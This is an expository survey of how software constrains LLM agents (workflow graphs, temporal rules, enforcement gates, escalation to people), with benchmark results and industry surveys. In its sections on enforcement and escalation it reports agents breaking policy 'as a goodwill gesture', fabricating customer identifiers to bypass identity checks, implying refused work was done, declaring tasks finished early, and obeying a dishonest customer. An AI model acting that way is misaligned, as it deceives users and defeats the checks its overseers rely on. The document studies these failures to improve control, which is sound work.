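These results show that strong models no longer need a pipeline for this work, but not how much one would reduce their performance. Newer benchmarks rarely test pipelines. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), for example, ran all nine of its models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, in agent software that let them choose their own steps. A pipeline could add at most three points to Claude Opus 5's score on SWE-bench Verified, but it might still save computation. Agentless used about 78,000 tokens per problem in 2024, while DeepSeek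 V4 Pro used about 764,000 in the minimal loop, although on a different set of problems.

### The same project with four degrees of control

The history of software repair mixes changes in models, training, sampling and structure. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, September 2026) separates them better by keeping the model, rules and tasks the same and varying only how the agent learns which steps are done, cancelled or still waiting for other steps.

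In each run, an agent helps with a purchasing project. The opening message lists the steps, such as requesting quotes and choosing a supplier, and which steps must come before which. Over 44 turns, a scripted user asks for steps out of order and cancels one halfway through. As traps, the user also asks for some steps too early and mentions finished ones in words that could be mistaken for a new request. A single mistake of this kind fails the run.

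The study compares four arrangements:

- The agent has only the transcript of the conversation.
- The agent also sees an accurate checklist with the status of every step.
- Software works out which step the user means and gives the agent a directive, for example that the step is already done.
- Software gives the same directive and also refuses any action that breaks the rules.

The last arrangement confines the agent less tightly than a predeclared workflow does, because the user chooses the order and can revise the plan. In the last two arrangements, the model itself turns the opening message into a graph, and the software marks a step as done only when it has a receipt.

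Zhang, Kweon and Han ran 128 ten-step projects in each arrangement. They tested Qwen3-235B with and without reasoning, meaning that it either thought at length before each reply or answered directly, and a smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B, without reasoning:

| How the agent learns the project's state | Qwen3-235B, no reasoning | Qwen3-235B, reasoning | Qwen3.6-35B, no reasoning |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Transcript only | 38% | 80% | 25% |
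| Checklist | 55% | 80% | 32% |
| Directives | 84% | 88% | 68% |
| Enforcement | 98% | 95% | 98% |

Enforcement added 60 points for Qwen3-235B without reasoning and 15 points with reasoning. The weights were the same, so this is good evidence that a more capable agent has less to gain. But the gain is not always small. On 15-step projects with more dependencies, the reasoning model succeeded in 63% of runs with the transcript, 88% with the checklist, 95% with directives and 93% with enforcement.

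In one run without reasoning, the agent had already obtained an insurance certificate when the user mentioned the paperwork again. With only the transcript, it obtained the certificate a second time. With the checklist, it noted that the step was already done but repeated it anyway. With a directive, it told the user the work was complete and took no further action.

The last row of the table is nearly flat because enforcement leaves the agent little to decide. Even a program with no memory that carries out every request would succeed in 99% of runs behind this gate, so the row measures the quality of the graph more than that of the model. Part of enforcement's lead over directives comes from strict scoring, which counts a step as repeated if the agent quotes the step's code and the new order number while refusing to do it. Under a more lenient count, the figures in the first column are 50%,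 79%, 90% and 98%.

Clear instructions mattered as much as reasoning. An earlier version of the opening message did not tell the agent to perform each step only once. With that version and slightly different traps, the reasoning model succeeded in only 29% of runs from the transcript, instead of 80%. A stronger model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, went from 16 successes in 32 runs to 32 when the researchers added the instruction and kept the traps the same, so it did not need a gate when it had reasoning and complete rules.

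### Which mistakes the software can detect

The same researchers tested enforcement on the airline tasks of τ²-bench. A model turned the airline's policy into 16 rules, and software checked every change to a booking against them. Qwen3-235B without reasoning improved from 39% to 54%, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 26 points for the gain. Qwen3.6-35B went from 73.0% to 75.5%, a difference that could easily be chance.

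The smaller model is also the newer one, and it was better at this job to begin with. It gained little because it rarely broke the rules. To see why this matters, let $v$ be the share of runs that fail because of a violation the software can detect, $k$ the chance that the agent completes the task after the software blocks the violation, and $b$ the share of runs that the software spoils by blocking a correct action. The gain in success is then roughly

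$$\text{gain} \approx vk - b.$$

For Qwen3-235B, $v$ was 24%. If the software spoiled no runs, a gain of 15 points means that the agent recovered in about five out of eight runs in which it attempted a detectable violation. Qwen3.6-35B attempted one in only 3.5% of its runs, so enforcement could not have added more than 3.5 points. Most of its harmful changes involved the wrong flight, payment method or passenger details in a booking that the rules allowed it to change. Like the refund that went to Ben's card, these actions passed the software's checks.

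A model's size is a poor guide to how often it breaks rules. The software detected violations in 24% of runs by GPT-4.1 mini but in 3% of runs by Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters. The four models also differ in age and training, so we cannot tell from this comparison why their violation rates differ.

In another benchmark, PM-Bench, an agent lives through a simulated week and has to notice when each of 81 planned tasks is due. The trigger might be the time or an event mentioned in passing, so software cannot tell from the status of a task whether to allow it. A model has to judge, and the gate enforces its judgement. The benchmark's score, which runs from 0 to 1, penalises both missed tasks and false alarms:

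| Arrangement | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3.6-35B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Transcript only | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Checklist | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Directives | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Enforcing the model's judgement | 0.70 | 0.55 |

With Qwen3.6-35B, the model that judged whether tasks were due recognised only 37% of the due ones. The gate refused about 21 selections per run, about 17 of which were correct. In the formula, $b$ was larger than $vk$. All runs used the same simulated week, so the exact scores may not carry over to other weeks.

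### When the recorded state is wrong

Enforcement can also fail on tasks that suit it if the software's record of the task is wrong. Zhang, Kweon and Han added errors to the record for 15-step projects. The success rate fell from 98% to 72% with an average of 0.8 errors per run, to 41% with about two, and to 6% with between six and seven.

The run failed in all 12 cases where the software's only error was marking an unfinished step as done, but in none of the 16 where the only error was a missing dependency. When a step was wrongly marked as done, the agent usually followed the directive and skipped it, so the gate had nothing to refuse. For example, if the refund software wrongly recorded that Ana had received her money, an agent that followed the directive would tell her she had. Rebuilding the record from the receipts would have corrected nearly all the affected decisions.

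The software can also misinterpret the user's requests. When another model reworded the requests, the software still identified the right step about 98% of the time, but success fell from 100% to 78% under enforcement and from 92% to 58% with directives. Agents that had only the transcript did no worse with the reworded requests.

When a gate refuses an agent's action, people can be misled into thinking the action was done. In 70 of 86 cases where the gate refused an action by Qwen3.6-35B, the agent's reply still read as if it had done the work. This stopped when the software passed the refusal to the agent before the agent replied.

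### Accepting a lower average for fewer disasters

Confinement can be worthwhile even if it lowers average success. A company may care more about never making certain mistakes, or about being able to explain what happened. A developer can inspect Agentless's three phases one at a time, whereas a free agent may take 30 or 40 turns and go wrong at any of them. In the COBOL study, the fixed version succeeded slightly less often, but its worst translations were slightly better.

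The airline tests show how little average success can reveal about rule-breaking. Over 100 runs, Qwen3-235B did the following:

| Arrangement | Success rate | Changes that broke a rule |
|---|---:|---:|
| No extra software | 39% | 26 |
| Software shows the relevant facts | 52% | 4 |
| Software warns but gives way if the agent insists | 49% | 8 |
| Software refuses | 54% | 0 |

The success rates in the last three rows are too close to tell apart, but only outright refusal stopped every rule-breaking change. In one run with warnings, the customer said a colleague had promised a cancellation. The agent acknowledged that the policy did not allow it but went ahead "as a goodwill gesture".

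Refusal can therefore make sense even for a strong model that would rarely break the rules anyway. If refusal lowers success by two percentage points but prevents violations in 3.5% of runs, it is worthwhile when one violation does more harm than about 0.6 successful cases do good. An improper cancellation might do that much harm, and a large payment to a stranger certainly would.

This argument only covers harm that the rules describe correctly. With enforcement, Qwen3.6-35B still made a wrong or unnecessary change in 26% of runs, down from 28.5%. It also did not become more consistent, solving 52% of tasks in all four attempts with enforcement and 56% without it. The rules can also be wrong. When a model translated the airline's policy again, without the corrections the researchers had made to the first version, the new rules would have blocked 10 of the 49 changes in the benchmark's reference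 solutions.

The gate also checks only one action at a time, so it would allow Claude Opus 4.5's route of upgrading a basic economy ticket before changing the flights. The reference solution to one of the airline tasks does the same. A company that objects to such combinations needs rules about sequences of actions, and a stronger model may find combinations that nobody has thought to prohibit.

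## Looser structure: rules, local freedom and escalation

Rules about the order of actions can supplement a workflow graph or replace it. If they replace it, the agent can take any route the rules don't forbid. A developer can also keep the graph but leave one step open, let someone change the graph while a case is running, or send difficult cases to a person. All of these can raise coverage, but most give up something the software could otherwise guarantee.

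### Four kinds of flexibility

In *Process Flexibility*, Schonenberg, Mans and colleagues (2008) sort the ways in which a business process can adapt:

| Kind of flexibility | What happens | Refund example |
|---|---|---|
| Design | The author draws alternative paths in advance | A branch for closed cards |
| Deviation | One case leaves the prescribed path, but the workflow stays the same | Skipping the parcel check when the courier admits losing the kettle |
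| Underspecification | The author leaves a step open, and someone fills it in during the case | A step called "solve the payment problem" |
| Change | Someone alters the workflow, for one case or for all of them | Adding a step that asks one customer for another account |

Any graph with branches has flexibility by design. The other kinds of flexibility are for cases the workflow's author couldn't specify how to handle in advance. Schonenberg and colleagues examined four systems built for flexibility and found that none offered every kind. They compared the systems' features but not their results, and left open which kinds real processes need most.

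The ADEPT system lets people change a single running case. After the payment to the closed card fails, an employee could add two steps to that customer's graph, "ask for another account" and a second "pay". The software first checks that the new graph is well formed, that every step will still receive its data, and that the change fits what has already happened. It would reject a new check before "approve" if the approval had already happened. Declare, a rule-based system, applies a similar test when someone changes the rules. A running case switches to the new rules if its history doesn't violate them, and otherwise finishes under the old ones.

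An agent that could make such changes itself would no longer be confined to a predeclared workflow, because it could add any path that was missing. The checks would still prevent deadlocks, but they wouldn't stop the agent from deleting the "check payment" step, because the graph is just as sound without it. A developer would have to protect the important steps separately or have a person approve each change.

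YAWL keeps the graph and limits the freedom to steps marked as open. When a case reaches an open step, the system selects a small workflow, called a worklet, from a collection. The step "Solve the payment problem" might have one worklet for closed cards and another for wrong order numbers, and a case that returns to the step can get a different one. An agent making the selection could choose among the worklets but not alter them. Software can check each worklet for soundness in advance, and a sound worklet can replace a step without making the rest of the workflow unsound, as long as the step never runs twice at the same time. But the agent may pick the wrong worklet, or the collection may have none that fits.

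YAWL also lets people write a new worklet during the case, which Schonenberg and colleagues consider a task for highly skilled people. A language model could try it too. Unlike a single-shot plan, its worklet would be written after the payment error, so the model would have information about what had gone wrong.

In case handling, the person responsible for a case can depart from the prescribed order. FLOWer, a commercial system widely used by insurers and other companies, lets staff skip a step, repeat it, go back to an earlier point or start a later step early. For example, an employee who suspects fraud can start an investigation early. An agent with these powers could go back and correct the order number in Ana's refund, but this wouldn't recover money already sent to Ben, because going back only changes the case's position in the workflow. Once staff or agents can skip steps, the software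 can no longer guarantee that a check took place and can at best record who skipped it. A developer might therefore let the agent repeat any check but let only a person skip one.

In a 2022 dissertation, Grumbach favours allowing deviation from the workflow because the alternatives require either a lot of modelling beforehand or remodelling during the case. This advantage is smaller for agents, since a language model can draft a new piece of workflow in seconds.

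### Rules in place of paths

A Declare model lists activities and the rules that restrict them, and allows anything the rules don't forbid. Designers make it more flexible by removing or weakening rules, whereas with a graph they have to add paths. Users must follow mandatory rules but can break optional ones.

A completed refund has five main activities: receive, check parcel, check payment, approve and pay. If each happens once, there are $5! = 120$ possible orders. The refund graph allows only two of them, because only the two checks can change places. If the only rules were that "receive" comes first and "approve" comes before "pay", 12 orders would be allowed, because the other four activities have $4! = 24$ orders and "approve" precedes "pay" in half of them.

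The agent gains ten orders, but the company may not want any of them. In six of the 12, the approval comes before both checks. In six, some of them the same, the money leaves before at least one check is complete, and in two it leaves before either. The graph ruled all this out without anyone having to think about it, because its arrows fixed the whole order. In a rule-based model, every rule the author omits is also a lost guarantee:

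| Rules | Orders allowed | What they guarantee |
|---|---:|---|
| None | 120 | Nothing |
| "Receive" first, "approve" before "pay" | 12 | No payment without approval |
| The same, with both checks before "pay" | 6 | No payment without approval and both checks |
| The same, with both checks before "approve" | 2 | The same order as in the graph |

The set with six orders shows the advantage of rules. The agent can provisionally approve a refund while the kettle is still in the post, but the company pays nothing until both checks are complete. If the company cares only about preventing payment before the checks, the graph was stricter than necessary.

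These counts assume that each activity happens exactly once, but Declare does not require this. One approval followed by two payments satisfies "approve before pay", so the customer could again receive 80 euros. The author could prevent this by adding a rule that "pay" happens exactly once, but suppose another rule requires a payment after every change of account. If the card turns out to be closed, the failed attempt counts as the one payment, and the agent cannot change the account because that would require a second. This restriction follows only from the two rules together, and researchers call it a hidden dependency. The author could avoid it by counting only successful payments.

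### How well people understand the rules

Haisjackl, Barba and colleagues (2014), in *Understanding Declare models*, asked people trained in Declare to think aloud while explaining models of real business processes and answering questions about them. Most participants understood single rules well but had considerable trouble with combinations of rules, including hidden dependencies. They were also confused by elements that look the same in Declare and in flowcharts but mean different things, so experience with graphs was sometimes a handicap. The study relied on close observation, so it shows which mistakes people make more reliably than how often they make them.

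A diagram of rules may not help people reason about them. *Do Declarative Process Models Help to Reduce Cognitive Biases* reports an experiment in which 75 people reasoned about business rules. Some had only a written description, and others also had a Declare diagram of the same rules, which lowered their performance. The participants were novices, and the experiment didn't test whether a workflow graph would have served them better.

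A manager could therefore read the two refund rules, agree with both, and not notice that they allow an approval before any check. Software can help by generating sample runs for the manager to judge, since an unchecked payment is easier to spot in a sequence of steps than in a list of rules.

### FlowAgent inside and outside its workflow

In *FlowAgent*, Shi, Cai and colleagues (2025) turned the arrows of a workflow into prerequisites. Their main example, an agent that books hospital appointments, has to check the hospital before the department and the department before the available times. But the patient can switch hospitals halfway through or ask an unrelated question, and the agent can respond without a separate arrow for each detour.

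Before the model chooses an action, the software lists the steps that are unavailable. If the model chooses an action with a missing prerequisite, the software rejects it and lets the model try again. For example, the agent cannot announce a booking it has not attempted, even if a patient says "just tell me the result". The software does not enforce the choice between branches. The model's prompt describes the branches in a written procedure, so the agent can still take the wrong one.

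Shi and colleagues compared FlowAgent with free agents that had the workflow in their prompt as text, code or a flowchart. A language model played the customers, and another judged whether they got what they wanted. In some sessions, the customers also changed their minds, skipped ahead or avoided questions. The table shows the success rates with GPT-4o, using the best of the three free agents in each case:

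| Dataset | Free agent, ordinary sessions | FlowAgent, ordinary sessions | Free agent, sessions with detours | FlowAgent, sessions with detours |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| In-house | 62.5% | 67.7% | 18.2% | 32.0% |
| STAR | 40.2% | 42.8% | 5.2% | 10.2% |
| SGD | 34.6% | 32.8% | 4.0% | 7.2% |

In ordinary sessions FlowAgent and the free agent performed similarly, with the free agent slightly ahead on SGD. When customers left the expected path, FlowAgent did better than the free agent on all three datasets, but its own success rate fell by more than half. Shi and colleagues describe this decline as slight, but even the share of subtasks completed fell from 85% to 75% on the in-house data, from 80% to 52% on STAR and from 84% to 57% on SGD. They did not test an agent confined to a fixed graph, so their results don't show how much capability the looser control recovers.

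The advice and the refusals both helped. In a separate test with detours on the in-house data, success fell from 57.3% to 55.7% without the refusals, and to 43.8% without either. On SGD, by contrast, most of the improvement came from the refusals.

*PolicyGuide* uses a second model to track each of the customer's requests through a workflow graph. Before every reply, that model tells the agent which step is still missing. The paper compares several systems on 40 telecom tasks, all with GPT 5.4, and counts a task as solved only if all four attempts succeed:

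| Arrangement | Tasks solved in all four attempts |
|---|---:|
| Free agent | 25.0% |
| The graph in the agent's own prompt | 32.5% |
| FlowAgent | 35.0% |
| A second model with the policy text but no graph | 35.0% |
| A second model with the graph | 67.5% |

The large gain came only when an outside model followed an explicit graph. On the full benchmark, the same arrangement added 42 percentage points in telecom, 16 in airline service and 2 in retail. More than half of the telecom policy's requirements prescribe an order, compared with less than 5% in the other two policies. This helps explain the telecom result, but not why airline service gained more than retail.

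*PolicyGuide* gives no firm guarantee. Its software intercepts the first unauthorised change to a customer's account but then lets such changes through until the customer's next message. An agent that ignored the advice and immediately tried again would succeed.

### Rules checked before each action

A developer can also drop the graph entirely and check each action against a list of rules. Elkoussy and Perez write theirs in a form of linear temporal logic, which describes how events may follow one another. In that notation, two rules for the refund agent might be

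$$\neg\,\text{pay}\;\mathbf{W}\;\text{approve} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbf{G}(\text{approve} \rightarrow \mathbf{F}\,\text{pay}).$$

The rule on the left forbids payment before an approval. The rule on the right requires every approval to lead eventually to a payment. Software can enforce the left-hand rule by refusing an early payment. It can't catch a breach of the right-hand rule until the run ends, because until then the agent could still pay.

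When their software blocked such violations but allowed them if the agent insisted, average compliance across seven models rose from about 76% to 85%, but the share of correct answers rose by only 1.9 percentage points. Following the procedure and getting the right answer were partly separate abilities. Without enforcement, DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 94% of tasks correctly with a compliance score of 0.74, while Qwen3-Next-80B answered only 43% correctly with a score of 0.87. The tasks used artificial arithmetic tools, so the effect may differ in real work.

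The same rules can also serve as a training signal. Elkoussy and Perez trained a small model with a reward based mainly on compliance. Its share of correct answers rose from 13% to 57%, and its average number of tool calls per task fell from 50 to 9. Such training can reduce the need for enforcement, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular run will follow the rules.

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, never let a violation through. If the model proposes a forbidden action, their system, Agent-C, makes it generate another until one complies or the attempts run out. They tested it on the retail and airline tasks of τ-bench:

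| Model | Retail, free | Retail, with rules | Airline, free | Airline, with rules |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-8B | 11.3% | 42.1% | 12.0% | 39.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 25.5% | 53.3% | 17.3% | 35.8% |
| GPT-5 | 71.0% | 73.6% | 38.0% | 42.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.5% | 80.5% | 42.0% | 43.5% |

These figures count a task as solved only if the agent also obeyed the policy, so part of the gain may come from tasks that the agent completed without the rules but in violation of the policy. By this measure, the rules improved every model's results, though only slightly for the strongest. They also reduced harm in 17 retail scenarios where a dishonest customer wanted something forbidden. Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful request in 29% of runs without the rules and in none with them.

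One rule requires refunds to go to the original payment method or to a gift card the customer already has. Someone with a closed card could therefore receive the 40 euros on a gift card, even though nobody wrote a branch for closed cards. The rule also stops the agent from paying into an account that the policy excludes. In one test, a customer who had paid by credit card demanded a refund to PayPal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to comply when it ran without constraints, but under Agent-C the agent refused and passed the case to a person.

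Writing the rule down correctly is still hard. The formal version accepts any payment method whose identifier contains "gift_card", but does not check who owns the card. This is harmless in τ-bench, where the tools reject payment methods outside the customer's profile. Without that check, the agent could send Ana's refund to Ben's gift card without breaking the rule.

Refusals are of little use if the agent doesn't know what to do next. In *The Verifier Tax* (2026), which also uses τ-bench, the software intercepted up to 94% of forbidden actions by two small models, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both successfully and safely. After a refusal, they recovered at most about a fifth of the time, and almost never in complex retail tasks. They often invented a customer's identifier to get past the identity check. Dantas and colleagues caution that this finding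 comes from a single study. The models' small size probably doesn't fully explain the poor results, since Qwen3-8B did much better under Agent-C, which keeps looking for a permitted action after a refusal.

Anand and colleagues go further and tell the agent which permitted action would bring it closer to finishing. Their system, MENTOR, treats the task as a game between the agent and its surroundings. At each point it identifies the actions that would leave no permitted way to finish, and those that would help complete an outstanding duty. It does not let the agent stop while a duty is open, until a limit on the number of calls is reached. An agent that had approved a refund would therefore get a reminder to pay it.

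On tasks adapted from the airline benchmark, the share that GPT-5.4 mini solved in all five attempts rose from 34% to 61%, and on retail tasks it rose from 21% to 40%. Claude Haiku 4.5 gained less, going from 55% to 64% on airline tasks and from 23% to 26% on retail tasks. MENTOR controls the agent's tool calls but not what the agent tells people, so Anand and colleagues do not consider it suitable for conversations with customers. MENTOR also relies on a strong model to translate the company's manual into rules, and compliance dropped when weaker models did the translation.

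### A free agent inside one step

Another option is to confine the agent for most of the process and let it work freely inside one step, such as the "resolve the problem" step for payment errors. As long as that step has no payment tool and leads back to the "decide" step, every payment still needs approval.

The software can add other guarantees even when no one can predict what the agent will do. A limit on calls and a deadline ensure that the step ends, and a final check can confirm that the new account belongs to the customer. But the agent might still promise the customer something company policy forbids, or misuse a tool it legitimately needs.

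*Learning Context-Free Grammars for Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Declarative Agentic Programming with Guarantees* (2026) applies a similar idea to an agent that works out the grammar of a file format or language from documentation and test runs. The program's structure determines where there is a choice, temporal rules remove some of the options, and the model chooses from the rest. One rule prevents the agent from using the test data during training. Others pass on expertise by encoding learning strategies, and some of these improved performance significantly.

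An open step can make up for a lot of missing coverage even if few cases reach it. Suppose the graph covers 80% of cases, and the confined agent solves 95% of those and none of the others. It solves 76% of all cases, which is less than a free agent with an 80% success rate. If the software detects three quarters of the uncovered cases and sends them to an open step, where the agent works freely and solves 60% of them, the total rises to 85%. Only 15% of all cases go to the open step.

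### Escalation to a person

When an agent is about to break a rule, the software in *AgentSpec* (2025) can end the run, ask the user whether to proceed, carry out an action chosen in advance, or have the model reconsider. Elkoussy and Perez warn that ending a run can do harm, for instance by leaving a transaction half finished. Asking the user works for a personal assistant, but a refund agent's user is often the customer, who shouldn't decide on exceptions to the returns policy. In that case, the software needs to ask an employee.

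The agent can decide to escalate, but its judgment shouldn't be the only safeguard. In the PayPal test, the dishonest customer's instructions were to complain and refuse a transfer to a human. If ordinary software escalates whenever a payment fails twice or a rule blocks the only remaining option, the customer cannot prevent escalation by persuading the agent.

The benchmarks in these experiments have no employees to escalate to, so they don't measure how much work escalation creates. A rough indication comes from the electronics manufacturer that Strong and Miller studied, where 100 employees checked and corrected about 100,000 orders a year, or roughly four per person per working day. But they used 1990s software and looked at every order.

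False alarms can easily make up most of the cases that employees review. Suppose a company receives 1,000 refund requests a day, 20 of which need a person. If the software correctly escalates 90% of these and wrongly escalates 5% of the other 980, employees receive 18 difficult cases and 49 ordinary ones. At 15 minutes each, the 67 cases take almost 17 hours, more than two people can do in an eight-hour day. The software misses the other two difficult cases. Employees who mostly see ordinary cases may also start to approve them without looking closely.

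The delay grows faster than the workload. In the simplest model of a queue, cases arrive at random, one person handles them in turn, and the time each takes also varies at random. If $s$ is the average handling time and $\rho$ the share of the working day that the cases fill, the average wait before the person starts on a case is

$$W = \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\,s.$$

With 15-minute cases and a workload that fills 80% of the day, customers wait an hour on average. At 95%, they wait almost five hours. That is only about five more cases a day, so a small fall in coverage or a slightly more cautious rule can cause a long backlog.

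The facts may change while a case waits. For example, the customer might get the money back by disputing the charge with their bank, and a refund would then pay them twice. The workflow should therefore repeat the payment check after the employee decides. The employee also needs to know which rule or error caused the escalation and what the agent has already done, especially whether it has paid out any money. Otherwise they have to reconstruct the case, as the clerks in Suchman's accounting office did with the missing page.

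## What companies put into production

Companies that run agents on real work mostly confine them and have people step in early. The most detailed evidence comes from *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025). Between April and November 2025, the researchers interviewed 20 teams whose agents served real users, 14 in production and 6 in pilots. They also surveyed 306 people who build agents and analysed the 86 responses about systems in production or pilot use.

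### How builders confine their agents

Sixteen of the 20 teams used a predefined workflow. One of these workflows helps clinicians get approval from health insurers. Its agent always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks, but it chooses how to complete each step. Only one team let its agent explore without constraints, and it did so in a sandbox where automated tests checked the agent's work before it could reach live systems.

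In the survey, 68% of 60 respondents said their agent takes at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 47% said fewer than five. These counts don't show whether the steps were fixed in advance, though Pan and colleagues treat them as a sign of static workflows. An agent that chooses its own steps may ask for approval after four, and a predeclared workflow may run for 30 steps unattended. The evidence that builders fix the path in advance therefore comes mainly from the 20 interviews. The team found its first interviewees through professional contacts and cautions against reading the results as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

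Reliability was the main reason for these limits. Interviewees said they restricted the number of steps because tasks were complex, the model's plans varied from run to run, and long runs were slow. Many also restricted what the agent could change. Six teams gave it read-only access. In one case, the agent diagnoses faults in a company's computer systems and proposes repairs, which engineers carry out.

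Pan and colleagues conclude that organisations deliberately trade capability for control, but they did not measure how much capability is lost. Most of the teams could not have given them a figure, since 15 of the 20 had no benchmark for their agent. Only 39% of survey respondents had compared their agent with existing software or human work, and even that comparison would not show the loss. Measuring it requires a comparison with an agent that has the same model and tools but is not confined to a predeclared workflow.

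### Later surveys count different things

Several other surveys also find that full autonomy is rare, but most come from companies with a commercial interest in AI. *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 495 American decision-makers for Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic. *The State of Enterprise Agentic AI in 2026*, by the software vendor ChapsVision, asked companies what they had deployed. Nylas, which sells communications infrastructure, surveyed 1,026 developers and managers in December 2025, according to the trade site PPC Land. *Share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes falls* (Plumb, 2026) reports a VentureBeat survey from August 2026.

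| Survey | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---:|
| Tully and colleagues | Deployments where the model plans, acts, observes the result and adapts: large companies | 16% |
| | The same: startups | 27% |
| ChapsVision | Respondents with any AI agent in production | 51% |
| | Respondents with an agent that ChapsVision considers a true one | 24% |
| Nylas, in PPC Land | Teams whose agents need no approval | 4% |
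| | Teams whose agents need approval for some actions | 53% |
| | Teams whose agents need approval for every action | 38% |
| Plumb | Organisations that let agents make some changes to live systems after automated checks alone, or plan to within a year | 56% |

Tully and colleagues provide the figures that come closest to measuring confinement, but they describe most of the remaining deployments as fixed sequences or routing around a single model call. Many are probably ordinary programs that use a model for one job, and nobody would have considered a free agent for them.

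Respondents' descriptions of their own systems are unreliable. In the Nylas survey, 59% said their systems ran complex workflows without human intervention, but only 4% let agents act without any approval. Answers about particular actions are more informative. About 65% would trust an agent to send an internal reminder without approval, 49% to email a customer, and 30% to change system settings.

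VentureBeat's figure was 56%, down from 75% a month earlier. Companies rarely change their practices that quickly, so much of the fall may reflect differences in who answered. The question also combined current practice with plans.

*Agentic AI in organisations* (Hickok, Iida and colleagues, 2026), a report for the OECD, draws on interviews with 25 of the 74 organisations contacted. None had deployed agents with unrestricted autonomy. The organisations commonly limited agents to certain tasks and required a person to approve irreversible actions such as payments or deleting data. Such limits don't require a workflow graph, since an agent can choose its own route to the point where it needs approval.

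Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude to classify almost a million tool calls by customers' agents. A person seemed to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls, and only 0.8% seemed irreversible. Human involvement was less common in the most complex tasks (67%) than in the simplest (87%). Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows.

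People also supervise differently as they gain experience. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns instead of 5%. They seem to have partly replaced approving actions in advance with watching the agent and stepping in.

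### What the laboratories recommend

Anthropic and OpenAI both advise developers to consider whether a task needs an agent before building one. In its 2024 essay, Anthropic says that a single model call, with retrieved information and a few examples, is enough for many applications. For others, it describes several workflows, from a fixed chain of calls to one model dividing the task among others. The latter suits programming jobs where nobody knows beforehand which files need changing. Anthropic reserves agents for open-ended problems where developers cannot predict the number of steps or write down a fixed path, and recommends testing them extensively in a sandbox.

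OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* recommends agents for work that is hard to reduce to rules, such as deciding whether to approve a refund, and says that conventional software may be enough for the rest. It suggests starting with one agent in a loop and adding others only if that agent struggles with complicated instructions or keeps choosing the wrong tools. It warns that graphs with every branch drawn in advance can become cumbersome as workflows grow more dynamic. OpenAI has an interest in making this argument because the guide presents the company's own toolkit as the alternative.

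OpenAI puts more of the control into the tools. Developers rate each tool by whether it can change anything, how reversible the change is and how much money is at stake, and the software can pause for a check before a risky call. An agent built this way could choose its own steps for the kettle refund but would have to stop before "pay".

In 2026, Anthropic made it possible for Claude Code to write its own workflow. *A harness for every task* (2026) describes this workflow as a program that starts separate agents, gives each one its own goal and combines their results. Developers could already write such programs by hand, but these tended to be generic because they had to work for every edge case. If Claude doesn't change the program during the run, the program is a predeclared workflow for one task, with agents that act freely within its steps. Unlike a single-shot planner, Claude can also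 examine the project before writing the program.

This structure is meant to address the ways a single agent can go wrong in a long run. In Anthropic's example, Claude addresses 35 of the 50 items in a security review and declares the job finished. A program that loops over all 50 would at least assign every item to an agent. Claude also tends to favour its own findings when asked to check them, and can lose sight of the original goal. However, these workflows may use far more tokens, and Anthropic says that most traditional coding tasks do not need a panel of five reviewers. Its advice is based on early experience with the feature, not on a controlled comparison.

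OpenAI also published a recipe in October 2025 for using a plan file on problems that take several hours, and another in February 2026 on skills, which are reusable instructions.

### Salesforce adds scripts

Salesforce sells Agentforce, a platform on which companies build agents for sales, customer service and other work. In October 2025, Salesforce (2025) introduced Agent Script, a language for setting parts of an agent's behaviour in advance, and told developers that their agents might be suffering from "brittle reasoning chains that fail in production".

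Salesforce's architects later said that the earlier agents could lose track of context in transactions with many steps. The agents had no record of which mandatory steps a customer had completed, so they sometimes went back to one that was already done. Developers also could not enforce the order of the steps. The new version, generally available since February 2026, lets software control some steps and leaves others to the model. A Salesforce representative told the trade site Salesforce Ben that 90% consistency is "not okay" in fields such as financial services and healthcare.

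Salesforce gives these reasons for a product it sells, and they don't measure how much the scripts helped. But the failures it describes resemble those in Zhang, Kweon and Han's purchasing projects. Unlike those researchers, Salesforce introduced better record-keeping and fixed control together, so we can't tell from its experience how much each contributed.

Salesforce also kept options that give the model more freedom. Kharrat, a product director at the company, lists six levels of control. At the lowest level, the model chooses its actions without instructions. The next four add written instructions, company data, stored variables and actions that always run the same way. The highest uses Agent Script. A bank could therefore script the identity check and leave the rest of the conversation to the model.

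### Anthropic removes sprints

An Anthropic engineer had the opposite experience while building software that makes Claude write complete applications. The project began with a good deal of structure, and the engineer removed parts of it as new models came out.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish its work too early when it estimated that it was near the limit of its context, the text a model can consider at once. The software therefore periodically cleared the context and started a fresh agent with a handover note. Claude Opus 4.5 largely avoided finishing early, so Anthropic dropped the resets. Three agents now shared the work. A planner expanded the user's request into a specification, a builder implemented one feature at a time in "sprints", and an evaluator tested the result of each sprint.

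With Claude Opus 4.6, the engineer removed the sprints too. The builder worked coherently for more than two hours without them, and the evaluator tested the application only after the builder had finished. The engineer kept the planner because the builder attempted less ambitious applications without it, and kept the evaluator because it still found missing functions, such as the ability to drag clips along the timeline in a music program.

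Removing much of the structure at once had made the results worse without showing which parts mattered, so the engineer began removing one component at a time. This was still not a controlled experiment, because the two examples Anthropic describes differed in both model and program. Opus 4.5 built a game maker with sprints, and Opus 4.6 built a music program without them. The engineer judged both. The results suggest that the newer model could manage without sprints, but not that sprints would have held it back.

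The sprints compensated for a weakness in the model, so a better model made them unnecessary. But a bank that scripts its identity check to satisfy a regulator would still need the script even if the model improved.

### The tasks that never reached production

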